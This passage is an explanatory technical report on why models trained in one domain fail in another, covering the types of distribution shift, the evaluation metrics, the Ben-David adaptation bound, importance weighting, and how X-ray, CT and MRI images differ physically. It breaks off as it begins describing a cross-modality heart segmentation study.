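# Why models trained in one domain often fail in another: X-ray to MRI and product reviews to social media

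## What a domain is and what can change between two of them

A machine-learning model that does well on the data its developers collected often does worse on data from somewhere else. Researchers call the setting that supplied the training data the source domain and the setting where the model is meant to be used the target domain. A distribution shift, also commonly called a dataset shift or domain shift, is any difference between the two domains in how inputs and labels occur together.

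This report uses two examples throughout. In the first, a hospital takes a neural network trained to find disease or outline organs in X-ray images and runs it on MRI scans. X-ray and MRI are different modalities, meaning types of imaging defined by their physics. An X-ray image records how much of a beam gets through the body, while an MRI scan records radio signals from the body's hydrogen. A radiologist recognises the same heart in both, but the network receives only grids of numbers, which differ between the two. In the second example, a company takes a classifier trained to label product reviews as positive or negative and runs it on social media posts. The language is the same, but the posts have their own slang and topics, and some sarcastically use words of praise to complain.

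### Training and the held-out test

Both models come from supervised training. Developers gather pairs of an input $x$ (an image, a review) and a label $y$ (pneumonia or no pneumonia, positive or negative). The model $f$ turns each input into a prediction, a loss function $\ell$ measures how far the prediction lies from the label, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, batch after batch, to lower the average loss

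$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

Any pattern that lowers this average is useful to the procedure, whether it comes from the disease or from the habits of one hospital.

A large model can partly memorise its training examples, so developers shuffle the collection, hold back a random portion and score the finished model on that. As in an opinion poll, a random sample estimates an average over the population it came from, and shuffling makes sure that the training and test examples come from the same population. The test score therefore estimates accuracy on further examples from the same hospitals, scanners and years, but not on a population nobody sampled. Even the estimate for the same population becomes less reliable if teams reuse the test set through many rounds of development. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) point out in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that this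 leaks information from the test set into the model.

Performance can drop even when two domains are very similar. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues, 2020) compared scores on random splits with scores on new text of the same general kind, such as news from a different agency or tweets from a later day. Random splits overestimated performance on the new text in all seven language tasks tested. One task was to detect whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had been swapped. The model made about 80% fewer errors than random guessing on the random split, but 45% fewer on sentences from a different collection of books.

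A similar drop can appear when the pool of examples and labels stays the same and only the rule for dividing it into training and test sets changes. Larson and Shah (2026), in *Splytters*, divided SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, in several ways. A simple classifier averaged 89.3% accuracy across the two classes on a random split. Its score was 29.1 points lower when the test set held the sentences least like the average one.

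### Four kinds of shift

Write $p(x, y)$ for the joint distribution, the probability of meeting input $x$ together with label $y$, with a subscript $s$ for source and $t$ for target. A distribution shift is then $p_s(x,y) \neq p_t(x,y)$, which leaves open what has changed. Factoring the distribution helps, and there are two ways to do it:

$$p(x,y) = p(y \mid x)\,p(x) = p(x \mid y)\,p(y).$$

The first version starts from an input, and each label has some probability of being correct for it. The second starts from the label. For example, a patient either has pneumonia or doesn't, and each condition tends to produce certain images.

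Covariate shift is a change in $p(x)$ while $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, by Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, simulates one using PadChest, a Spanish collection of chest X-rays from two scanners. Varying the share of images from each scanner changes the mix of images without changing the correct diagnosis for any of them. In one experiment with text, Larson and Shah trained a sentiment classifier on short sentences (7.2 words on average) and tested it on long ones (15.3 words). A second classifier could tell the two sets apart almost perfectly, yet sentiment accuracy did not fall. A covariate shift can therefore be easy to detect but harmless, provided the model is as good on the new inputs as on the old.

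Prevalence shift, which many papers call label shift, is a change in $p(y)$ while $p(x \mid y)$ stays the same. About 4% of the PadChest images show pneumonia, and Roschewitz and colleagues also built test sets where 20% do, as might happen in a bad winter. Positive labels are more common in product reviews than in tweets. *Overcoming the J-Shaped Distribution of Product Reviews* reports that between 72% and 78% of Amazon ratings for books, DVDs and videos in 2005 had four or five stars, and Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020), in *The polarity of online reviews*, found the same skew towards positive ratings in over 280 million reviews from 25 platforms. The English test set in *SemEval-2017 Task 4* (Rosenthal, Farra and Nakov, 2017), a competition in classifying tweets, had 12,284 tweets, of which 2,375 (19%) were positive, 5,937 neutral and 3,972 negative. Part of that contrast comes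 from the neutral category and from the organisers' choice of trending topics, but a classifier that leans towards "positive" when in doubt will still do worse on the tweets.

Under concept shift, $p(y \mid x)$ changes because the correct label for the same input has changed. Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, give revised diagnostic criteria as one cause. Suppose a guideline lowers the size at which a lung nodule counts as suspicious. The same scan could then change from "clear" to "suspicious". In text, "It made me cry" is praise in a review of a novel and a complaint in a post about a phone bill. The correct label depends on context that $x$ leaves out. Abdelsamea and colleagues rank concept shift as the most severe type because the function the model has learned is now wrong.

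Annotation shift also changes $p(y \mid x)$ in the recorded data, but only the labelling procedure differs, not the underlying condition. Castro and colleagues mention hospitals with different grading scales, or trainees labelling in one place and senior radiologists in another. In a text example, Rosenthal and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate each tweet twice, once for its overall sentiment and once for its sentiment towards a topic. One sample tweet, from a fan for whom a Saturday without the football club Leeds United doesn't feel normal, was weakly negative overall but highly positive towards the club. A classifier trained on labels from one instruction and tested on labels from the other would be marked wrong on such a tweet even if it had learned its original task correctly.

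The formulas alone cannot distinguish concept shift from annotation shift, and Castro and colleagues treat "annotation shift" as roughly the medical term for concept shift. The difference matters because if only the labelling has changed, the labels may need correcting rather than the model.

Prevalence shift can mislead in a similar way. If pneumonia becomes more common, a faint shadow on a film becomes more likely to mean pneumonia, so $p(y \mid x)$ changes too, even though sick lungs look the same as before. Which factor can be expected to stay fixed depends on where the labels come from. Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether editing the image first would have changed the label. It wouldn't change a biopsy result, because the disease causes both the result and the appearance, so $p(x \mid y)$ is the natural factor to hold fixed. It would change a tumour outline that a radiologist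 drew by hand, because the image causes the label, so $p(y \mid x)$ is the better candidate. The two text domains differ in the same way, because a reviewer's stars and words both come from the reviewer's opinion, whereas the tweet labels come from strangers reading the words.

### Real shifts are mixtures

Two real domains seldom differ in only one factor. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) compares skin-condition images from clinics in the United States with images from Australia and New Zealand, where the equipment, patients, disease rates and season all differed. In *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, Tasche (2026) analyses a type of shift that arises when a prevalence shift and a covariate shift follow one another, and notes that critics have found either assumption alone too narrow for common problems. Mixed shifts are hard to correct because each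 remedy suits a particular kind of shift. Recalibrating a model's outputs often repairs a prevalence shift, but Roschewitz and colleagues warn that it can badly degrade a model when the cause is a covariate shift.

Moving from reviews to posts plausibly involves all four kinds. Castro and colleagues list a change of modality, such as moving from X-ray to MRI, among the ways in which the measurement changes while the anatomy does not, which would make it a covariate shift. But the condition that $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same assumes that one can compare the two domains at the same $x$, and no MRI scan occurs in a set of X-rays. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) makes the formal point that the usual definitions of a change in $p(y \mid x)$ break down when the inputs of the two domains do not overlap. The X-ray data therefore do not determine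 what the network should output for an MRI scan.

### How evaluators keep score

Measuring how much worse a model performs in a new domain requires a score, and the common scores react differently to the shifts above. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers used data from 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012, and a later study tested it on 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019. Testing a finished model on labelled data from a place or source not used to build it is called external validation.

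With a threshold of 10%, ADNEX flagged 578 women, of whom 414 had a malignant tumour (true positives) and 164 did not (false positives). It cleared 316, of whom 296 had a benign tumour (true negatives) and 20 a malignant one (false negatives). From these four counts:

- Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right: (414 + 296) / 894 = 0.79.
- Precision is the share of flagged women who have a malignant tumour: 414 / 578 = 0.72.
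- Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of malignant tumours that the model flags: 414 / 434 = 0.95.
- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.72 × 0.95 / (0.72 + 0.95) = 0.82. It is high only if both are.

Accuracy is misleading when one class is rare. At PadChest's pneumonia prevalence of 4%, a model that always predicts "no pneumonia" is 96% accurate but has a recall of zero. Precision changes with prevalence even if the model's error rates on sick and healthy patients stay the same. A model that flags 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones has a precision of 0.27 at a prevalence of 4% and 0.69 at 20%. F1 also changes with prevalence because it is calculated from precision and recall. It ignores true negatives, so it also depends on which class is called positive. In the ADNEX data, treating benign tumours as the positive class lowers F1 from 0.82 to 0.76.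 Of the 32 measures that Van Calster and colleagues assess, F1 is the only one that fails both of their main criteria, though it remains very common in papers on text.

AUC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so chance is 0.5. If two sick patients get scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two healthy ones get 0.6 and 0.1, only one of the four sick-healthy pairs is in the wrong order (0.4 against 0.6), and the AUC is 0.75. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91. A pure prevalence shift does not change the expected AUC, which makes AUC useful for telling shifts apart. Rescaling the scores does not change it either. If every ADNEX probability were divided by 100, the AUC would still be 0.91, but no patient would reach the 10% threshold.

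The usual measure for outlining organs and tumours is the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the sum of their sizes. If the model marks 10 pixels, the true region has 6, and they share 4, then Dice is 2 × 4 / (10 + 6) = 0.5. Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2021), in *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics*, note that this is F1 calculated over pixels instead of patients. Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics Reloaded*, single out the problem that small errors lower Dice much more when the target is small. Shifting the predicted region sideways by one pixel lowers a perfect score of 1 to 0.95 for a 20-by-20-pixel square, but to 0.5 for a 2-by-2 square.

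### A two-word classifier

A toy example puts the pieces together. Imagine a sentiment classifier that checks for two words. If a text contains "great", the output is positive. If it contains "refund", the output is negative. If it contains neither, the output is positive, because most such texts in the training reviews were. No text contains both. Here are ten held-out reviews and ten posts:

| Word in the text | True label | Output | Reviews | Posts |
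|---|---|---|---|---|
| "great" | positive | positive (right) | 4 | 1 |
| neither | positive | positive (right) | 4 | 1 |
| neither | negative | positive (wrong) | 1 | 4 |
| "refund" | negative | negative (right) | 1 | 4 |

The classifier labels 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 out of 10 reviews correctly, but 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 out of 10 posts, so its accuracy falls from 90% to 60%.

The change from reviews to posts is a pure prevalence shift. The proportion of positive texts falls from 80% to 20%, while $p(x \mid y)$ stays the same. In both domains, half of the positive texts contain "great" and half of the negative ones contain "refund", so the classifier is right about every positive text and half of the negative ones. The share of texts containing "refund" rises from 10% to 40%, which might suggest a covariate shift, but $p(y \mid x)$ changes too. Among texts with neither word, 80% of the reviews are positive,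 compared with 20% of the posts. The repair is small, since switching the default for these texts to negative returns accuracy on the posts to 90%, though it lowers accuracy on the reviews to 60%.

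## Why low error in the source domain guarantees little in the target

The two-word classifier got 90% of the reviews right and 60% of the posts. A company with labelled reviews and unlabelled posts would want to know beforehand how far accuracy could fall. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) proved an upper limit on the target error of a two-class model, and much of the later theory builds on it or tries to improve it.

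### The Ben-David bound

Let $\varepsilon_S(h)$ be the share of source inputs that a model $h$ labels wrongly, and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ the share of target inputs. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the class of models that training could have produced, such as every linear classifier over a fixed vocabulary. Then every $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) + \lambda.$$

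An ordinary held-out test estimates the source error. The middle term measures how different the inputs are. Take any two models in $\mathcal{H}$ and record how often they disagree with each other on source inputs and how often on target inputs. Half the divergence is the largest gap between those two rates that any pair can produce:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) = \sup_{h,h' \in \mathcal{H}} \left| \Pr\nolimits_S[h(x) \neq h'(x)] - \Pr\nolimits_T[h(x) \neq h'(x)] \right|.$$

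It lies between 0 and 1 and does not depend on labels. The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest value of $\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_T(h)$ that a single model in the class can reach.

The proof compares $h$ with the best shared model, $h^*$. On the target, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree, so $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is at most $\varepsilon_T(h^*)$ plus their rate of disagreement there. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on the source by at most half the divergence. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most $\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_S(h^*)$. Combining these three inequalities gives the bound. With finite samples, the bound has another term, which shrinks as the number of unlabelled examples grows.

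The divergence depends on the class of models because a change in the inputs matters only if it changes how often some pair of models disagrees. If $\mathcal{H}$ contains only "always positive" and "always negative", the divergence is zero for any two domains. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) uses this limiting case to explain the definition. If $\mathcal{H}$ instead contains every possible function, two of them agree on every X-ray and disagree on every MRI scan, so half the divergence is 1, its maximum. A large neural network is much closer to this second case.

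Suppose a review classifier has a source error of 0.05, half the divergence between reviews and posts is 0.60, and $\lambda$ is 0.02. The bound on the target error is then 0.05 + 0.60 + 0.02 = 0.67. Tossing a coin gives an error of 0.50 on a two-class task, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the classifier will do better than chance on posts. Perfect accuracy on reviews would lower the bound only to 0.62.

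These invented numbers are not extreme. Ben-David and colleagues used Amazon reviews of five kinds of product, with clothing as the target domain, and estimated the divergence by training a classifier to tell the domains apart. For books and for DVDs, the distance alone was well above 1/2, and this method tends to underestimate it. The estimates were still useful for ranking the source domains, since more distant ones gave higher error on clothing reviews.

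### The error of the best shared model

$\lambda$ is large when many texts need different labels in the two domains, as "It made me cry" does in a book review and in a post about a phone bill. Suppose both domains have the same mix of texts and 20% of those texts need different labels. The divergence is then zero, but a model that labels every review correctly gets 20% of the posts wrong. Any single model gives each of these texts the same label in both domains and so is wrong in at least one, which makes $\lambda$ at least 0.20.

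Aligning the inputs cannot help when they already match. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states that if two target domains have the same inputs but conflicting labels, a learner with labels only from the source cannot guarantee low error on both.

$\lambda$ also depends on which features the models can use. A model that uses only the words "great" and "refund", like the two-word classifier, can correctly classify texts containing either word in both domains. Labeling all other texts positive adds 10 points of error on reviews and 40 on posts, while labeling them negative adds 40 on reviews and 10 on posts. Either way, the errors sum to 0.50, so $\lambda$ is 0.50 even though only prevalence shifted and no text changed its meaning. The shares of "great" and "refund" each differ by 30 points between the domains, so half the divergence is 0.30.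 The bound is then 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.50 = 0.90, while the actual error on posts was 0.40.

A model that uses every word can do better. Ben-David and colleagues treat $\lambda$ as negligible for their product reviews because a classifier with positive weights on all positive words and negative weights on all negative ones should work for any product. That is a judgement about language, which they could not infer from the unlabelled data. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, notes that nobody can estimate $\lambda$ in general without target labels. Ben-David and colleagues remark that with enough target labels to estimate it well, there would be no need to adapt a source model. In their illustration, which uses values close to those of their review data, the bound favours ignoring the source data once there are about 3,130 labelled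 target examples, however many source examples are available.

### Making the two domains look alike

Since source error is usually low already and $\lambda$ can't be observed, many domain adaptation methods try to reduce the divergence. In domain-adversarial training, one network turns each input into a set of features, a second network predicts the domain from those features, and the first learns to produce features that make this prediction fail. If it succeeds completely, the features have the same distribution in both domains, and researchers call them invariant.

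But the transformation can raise $\lambda$. Zhao and colleagues show this with an example in which each input is a single number. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the correct label is positive above −1/2. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the correct label is positive below 3/2. The rule "positive between −1/2 and 3/2" is right in both domains, so $\lambda$ is 0. Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input spreads both sets evenly between 0 and 1. Their distributions now match exactly, but the positives are in the upper half for the source and the lower half for the target. Any label a model gives a point is wrong in exactly one domain, so the two errors sum to 1, and a model with no source error gets every target input wrong.

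Differing label proportions alone can cause a milder version of this. If a model's features are identically distributed in both domains, it must predict "positive" equally often in both. Suppose 80% of reviews and 20% of posts are positive. A model that is perfect on reviews will then label 80% of posts positive and mislabel at least 60% of them. Zhao and colleagues prove more generally that, with invariant features, the source and target errors must sum to at least half the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the label distributions, a measure of difference that runs from 0 to 1. In this example, that lower bound is only 0.14, weaker than the 60% found by simple counting. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that methods which seek invariant features and low source error are "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ.

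Zhao and colleagues also ran domain-adversarial training on three collections of digit images with differing label proportions. In all four source-target pairings they plotted, target accuracy rose quickly, within ten iterations, and then declined slowly while source accuracy kept improving. The decline fits the theory, although the experiment does not rule out other causes. The early rise means that adaptation helped at first, but invariance is harmful past a certain point, which cannot be identified from source accuracy.

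### Reweighting the source examples

Importance weighting leaves the inputs alone and changes how much each source example counts. Each one gets the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{p_t(x)}{p_s(x)},$$

so inputs that are common in the target and rare in the source count for more. If $L(x)$ is the model's average loss on input $x$, then

$$\sum_x p_t(x)\,L(x) = \sum_x p_s(x)\,w(x)\,L(x),$$

and the weighted average over the source equals the plain average over the target. Developers can use the same weights in training or in evaluation.

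Suppose a hospital tests a model on 100 labelled X-rays, 90 from scanner A and 10 from scanner B, and wants to estimate its error at a clinic where 9% of images come from A and 91% from B. It weights each image by its scanner's share at the clinic divided by that scanner's share in the test set, which is 0.09/0.90 = 0.1 for A and 0.91/0.10 = 9.1 for B. If the model gets 9 of the A images and 3 of the B images wrong, its unweighted error is 12%, but its weighted error is (9 × 0.1 + 3 × 9.1)/100 = 28%. This correction is right if both scanners' error rates are the same at the clinic. However, the estimate depends almost entirely on the ten B images, and one more mistake among them would raise it to 37%.

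The effective sample size expresses this loss as a number of equally weighted examples:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{100^2}{90 \times 0.1^2 + 10 \times 9.1^2} \approx 12.$$

The 100 labels the hospital paid for give only about as much precision as 12 would. In *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, Maia Polo and Vicente (2020) show that using fewer input features can raise the effective sample size, and recommend reducing dimensions before weighting. But if a discarded feature was relevant to the label, $p(y \mid x)$ may no longer match across the domains.

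In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) state that the method requires a pure covariate shift, which cannot be tested directly with the available data, and a ratio $p_t/p_s$ that stays below some fixed limit. They extend the weights to hospital records in which only patients selected for a test have a known outcome. On intensive-care data, their estimates tracked the true target error more closely than methods that corrected for only the shift or only the missing outcomes.

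Importance weighting fails where the source has no examples. For a model trained only on X-rays, $p_s(x)$ is zero at every MRI scan, so the ratio $p_t(x)/p_s(x)$ is undefined there. Every X-ray has $p_t(x) = 0$ and gets a weight of zero, which makes the weighted error zero for every model, regardless of its accuracy. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) relaxes the usual requirement that the ratio have a fixed upper bound, but still requires the ratio to exist.

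*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives an example in which adaptation is impossible without overlap between the domains or some further assumption. For X-rays and MRI, the assumption might be that a network can discard brightness and texture and keep the shape of the heart. We can use unlabelled MRI scans to check whether the resulting features match those from X-rays, but not whether they retain the information the label depends on.

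### How far the worst case is from the usual one

Few papers that prove such bounds compute them. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, did so for neural networks under deliberately favorable conditions. In one task, the source was the chest X-ray collection CheXpert mixed with 20% of another collection, ChestX-ray14, and the target was the rest of ChestX-ray14. The domains therefore overlapped, and no importance weight exceeded about 11. All four bounds were still above 1, so they told us nothing, since an error rate cannot exceed 1. Some became informative after they used part of the training data to set the starting point of the analysis. The tightest bound that needed no target labels relied on importance weights that they assumed were known exactly. It also applies to an average over randomly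 perturbed networks, not to the single network a hospital would install.

Accuracy can stay the same even when the bound is near 1. Larson and Shah's short and long sentences were almost perfectly distinguishable, yet sentiment accuracy held up. Across many benchmarks, models that do better in the source domain also tend to do better in the target, a pattern that a worst-case bound does not predict. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) explain in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* that this happens because the divergence allows for the most damaging pair of models in the class, while the true labels are not chosen to defeat a particular classifier.

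The replacement bound applies only to the model being evaluated. It uses a simple second model, the critic, trained to agree with the first on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs. The bound is the source error plus the gap between the two disagreement rates and a sampling term. It holds if the model's error rises from source to target by no more than its disagreement with the critic does, an assumption that unlabelled data cannot prove. On 11 image benchmarks, the main version held in 99% of cases for models trained without domain-adversarial methods, and it differed from the true error by 15 percentage points on average. It held in only 75% of cases for models trained with those methods, because they obscure the differences between domains that the critic relies on.

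In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) then found that training the critic with a smooth loss in place of disagreement itself can produce a critic that falls short of the maximum disagreement, which makes the bound too low. Their corrected loss gave a larger gap in almost 80% of the scenarios they tested.

Stavropoulos tightens the classical bound in another way. He trains a model so that no candidate in the class disagrees with it much more often than with the true source labels. The source error then drops out of the bound, leaving a divergence specific to the trained model, a small remainder, and $\lambda$, which is unavoidable in the worst case. In the invented example, this would lower the bound from 0.67 to about 0.62 if the other terms stayed the same.

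Another line of work requires the algorithm either to return a model with low target error or to reject the target data, and it must not reject when the two domains are the same. Rejection would be useful when a model trained on X-rays is given MRI scans. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved that, with no assumptions about the input distributions, rejecting whole datasets is computationally equivalent to rejecting individual inputs. Both are computationally hard even for linear classifiers, so efficient algorithms need assumptions about the training data or extra labels on inputs the algorithm chooses. The version they study also assumes that one rule labels both domains correctly, so it does not protect against concept shift.

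## How X-ray, CT and MRI give different numbers for the same body

The numbers that a network receives from X-ray, CT and MRI represent different physical quantities. Each number in an ordinary X-ray image depends on everything the beam passed through along one line. A CT (computed tomography) scanner also uses X-rays, but calculates how strongly the tissue at each point weakens them. The numbers in an MRI scan depend on both the tissue and the scanner's settings.

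### Attenuation along a line and at a point

Every tissue weakens an X-ray beam at some rate per centimetre, known as its attenuation coefficient $\mu$. If a beam enters the body with intensity $I_0$ and crosses tissues with coefficients $\mu_1, \mu_2, \ldots$ and thicknesses $d_1, d_2, \ldots$, the Beer–Lambert law gives the intensity that reaches the detector:

$$I = I_0\, e^{-(\mu_1 d_1 + \mu_2 d_2 + \cdots)}.$$

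The logarithm of $I_0/I$ is the sum in the exponent, so each pixel adds up everything between the X-ray tube and the detector.

Suppose a ray crosses 4 cm of chest wall with a coefficient of 0.20 per centimetre and 16 cm of lung with a coefficient of 0.05. The sum is 0.80 + 0.80 = 1.60, and 20% of the beam gets through. If a tumour with a coefficient of 0.20 replaces 1 cm of lung, the sum rises to 1.75 and 17% gets through. A chest wall 0.75 cm thicker, with no tumour, would give the same pixel value. Radiologists and neural networks must use the surrounding pixels to tell the two cases apart.

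This form of the law assumes a beam of a single energy, but real beams contain a mix of energies. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2024) lists the beam's spectrum, dose and angle among the factors that can change an X-ray image of the same patient.

A CT scanner measures such sums from many directions around the body, and its software solves for the coefficient at each point. The result is a stack of slices on the Hounsfield scale, which sets water to 0 and air to −1,000:

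$$\text{HU} = 1000 \times \frac{\mu - \mu_{\text{water}}}{\mu_{\text{water}} - \mu_{\text{air}}}.$$

If water has a coefficient of 0.20 and air has one close to 0, the lung in the example has a value of −750 and the tumour has a value of 0. The tumour raised the X-ray sum by only 9%, but on a CT slice its value is 750 units higher than that of the lung around it.

Water measures close to 0 Hounsfield units on any calibrated CT scanner, so developers can apply one fixed conversion to every scan. Thaler, Urschler and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-aware Random Convolution and Source Matching for Domain Generalization*, divide Hounsfield values by 2,048 and clip the results to the range from −1 to 1.

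### MRI brightness depends on the settings

The magnet of an MRI scanner lines up hydrogen nuclei, most of them in the body's water and fat. A radio pulse knocks them out of line, and the scanner records the signal they give off afterwards. For a standard series of pulses, the spin echo, the signal from a point is approximately

$$S \propto \rho\,\bigl(1 - e^{-TR/T_1}\bigr)\,e^{-TE/T_2}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the density of hydrogen, $T_1$ is the time constant for the nuclei to line up again, and $T_2$ is the time constant for their signal to fade. The operator chooses $TR$, the time between pulses, and $TE$, the delay before the scanner records the signal. A short $TR$ makes tissues with a long $T_1$ dark, because they have had little time to recover. A long $TE$ makes tissues with a short $T_2$ dark, because their signal has already faded.

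*Relaxation time of brain tissue in the elderly assessed by synthetic MRI* gives average values for the whole brain. White matter had a $T_1$ of 904 milliseconds and a $T_2$ of 70. The cerebrospinal fluid around it had a $T_1$ of 3,742 and a $T_2$ of 599. With equal hydrogen densities, two typical choices of settings give these signals, as fractions of the maximum:

| Settings | White matter | Fluid |
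|---|---|---|
| $TR$ = 500 ms, $TE$ = 15 ms | 0.425 × 0.807 = 0.34 | 0.125 × 0.975 = 0.12 |
| $TR$ = 4,000 ms, $TE$ = 100 ms | 0.988 × 0.239 = 0.24 | 0.657 × 0.846 = 0.56 |

The fluid is about a third as bright as white matter at the first settings and more than twice as bright at the second. Fluid contains more hydrogen than white matter, but it would need 2.8 times as much as white matter to be equally bright at the first settings. Radiologists call the first image T1-weighted and the second T2-weighted. *Using magnetic resonance imaging to assess visual deficits*, a review, describes the same reversal in practice.

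The formula gives only relative brightness. The recorded number also depends on the receiving coil, the amplifier and the software, so MRI has no counterpart to the Hounsfield scale. Even $T_1$ changes with the magnet's strength. *Towards a barrier-free anthropomorphic brain phantom for quantitative magnetic resonance imaging* cites values of 700 to 1,700 milliseconds for white matter at 3 tesla, a common strength in hospitals. *In vivo T1 and T2 relaxation time maps of brain tissue* measured about 275 milliseconds at 0.05 tesla. At that strength, the settings in the first row would give white matter 0.72 of its maximum signal instead of 0.34.

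Changing the MRI settings can be enough to make a network fail. Han, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Symmetric Adaptation Network for Cross-modality Medical Image Segmentation*, trained a network to outline brain tumours on T2-weighted scans and tested it on other kinds of MRI from the same collection. Its Dice score was 4.2% on T1-weighted scans, compared with 73.2% for a network trained on such scans. On FLAIR scans, which look much like T2-weighted ones, it scored 65.2%, compared with 85.6% for a network trained on FLAIR. All of these are MRI scans, so the name of the modality is a poor guide to how well a network will transfer.

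### An MRI scan inside a network trained on CT

Software rescales an image before it enters the network. If a hospital kept using Thaler and colleagues' CT conversion on an MRI scan with values from 0 to 3,000, the black air around the patient would enter the network as 0, the value of water on CT. No part of the scan would have the negative values that represent air and fat on CT.

Developers therefore usually rescale each MRI scan using its own statistics, for example by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. This puts the numbers in a suitable range but keeps their order, so a region that was darker than its neighbour stays darker.

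The next step is a layer of small filters, each of which computes a weighted sum of neighbouring pixels. Take a filter with the weights (−1, 0, +1), which subtracts the left pixel from the right one. Suppose muscle has a value of 0.4 on a CT slice and the dense bone to its right has a value of 0.9. The filter outputs +0.5 at the boundary. On an MRI slice, where dense bone is dark, the values might be 0.4 and 0.1, so the filter outputs −0.3. Many networks then set negative outputs to zero, so a filter that marked the left edge of the bone on CT outputs zero there on MRI and marks the right edge instead. Filters with the opposite signs do detect the left edge on MRI, but the later layers learned their weights from the CT pattern.

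In *Improve Cross-Modality Segmentation by Treating T1-Weighted MRI Images as Inverted CT Scans*, Häntze, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested how much reversed contrast matters. They ran TotalSegmentator, a network trained on CT to outline many parts of the body, on abdominal MRI scans of 100 patients with kidney cancer. On T1-weighted scans, its mean Dice score over 24 structures was 4%. Swapping light and dark raised it to 28%. Inversion also turns the air around the patient white. When the researchers made that air black again, as it is on CT, the score rose to 53%. Scores improved even for organs deep inside the body, so the network's output there must have depended partly on the background.

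On T2-weighted scans, inverting the images lowered the score from 28% to 6%. Häntze and colleagues suggest this is because water is bright on these scans, so most organs are already brighter than their surroundings. Their reference outlines for the 24 structures came from another network, so the scores partly measure agreement between two models. Still, inversion had opposite effects on T1 and T2 scans, which is strong evidence that it matters whether organs are brighter or darker than their surroundings.

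Inverting an image cannot fully convert MRI into CT, because tissues with the same brightness in one modality can differ in the other. Air and dense bone are both dark on MRI but lie near opposite ends of CT's Hounsfield scale. Inversion turns both bright, which matches CT for bone but not for the air-filled lungs. Häntze and colleagues found the lungs hard to outline in every MRI sequence they tested.

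Thaler and colleagues show a similar rearrangement in the heart. In their example MRI scan, the blood in the left and right ventricles is about equally bright, and both stand out from the muscle. In the CT scan, the right ventricle resembles the muscle, while the left ventricle clearly differs from both. A rule that depends only on a pixel's brightness gives equally bright pixels the same new value, so it cannot make the two ventricles in the MRI scan differ as they do on CT.

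Going from X-ray to MRI, rather than from CT to MRI, also changes the image from a projection to a slice. On a frontal chest X-ray, the heart, spine and ribs overlap, and the edge of the heart is the edge of its shadow. An MRI slice shows the heart's chambers at one depth with nothing in front of them. Adding up the slices of an MRI volume would produce an overlapping image, but it would not show X-ray attenuation, because air and dense bone would both add very little to the total.

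Tests of a network trained on X-rays and run unchanged on MRI are hard to find. *Multi-stage transfer learning for lung segmentation using portable X-ray devices* (2020) describes a network trained to outline brain tumours on MRI and then trained further on chest X-rays, on the grounds that both kinds of image contain similar gradients and textures. Because of that further training, the study cannot show how well a network works unchanged on a new kind of image. Most measurements concern CT and MRI, because both give slices on which annotators can mark the same organs. These measurements leave out the effect of projection, which flattens the body into a single X-ray image, so they may understate the gap between X-ray and MRI.

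### How far accuracy falls

Chen, Dou and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Bidirectional Cross-Modality Adaptation via Deeply Synergistic Image and Feature Alignment*, used 20 MRI and 20 CT volumes of the heart from different patients, training on 16 volumes of each modality and testing on the other four. The task was to outline the ascending aorta, the blood in the left atrium, the blood in the left ventricle, and the muscle around that ventricle. They cropped every volume around the heart and rescaled it to the same mean and variance, so the network didn't have to find the heart in a larger scan or deal with a different range of numbers.

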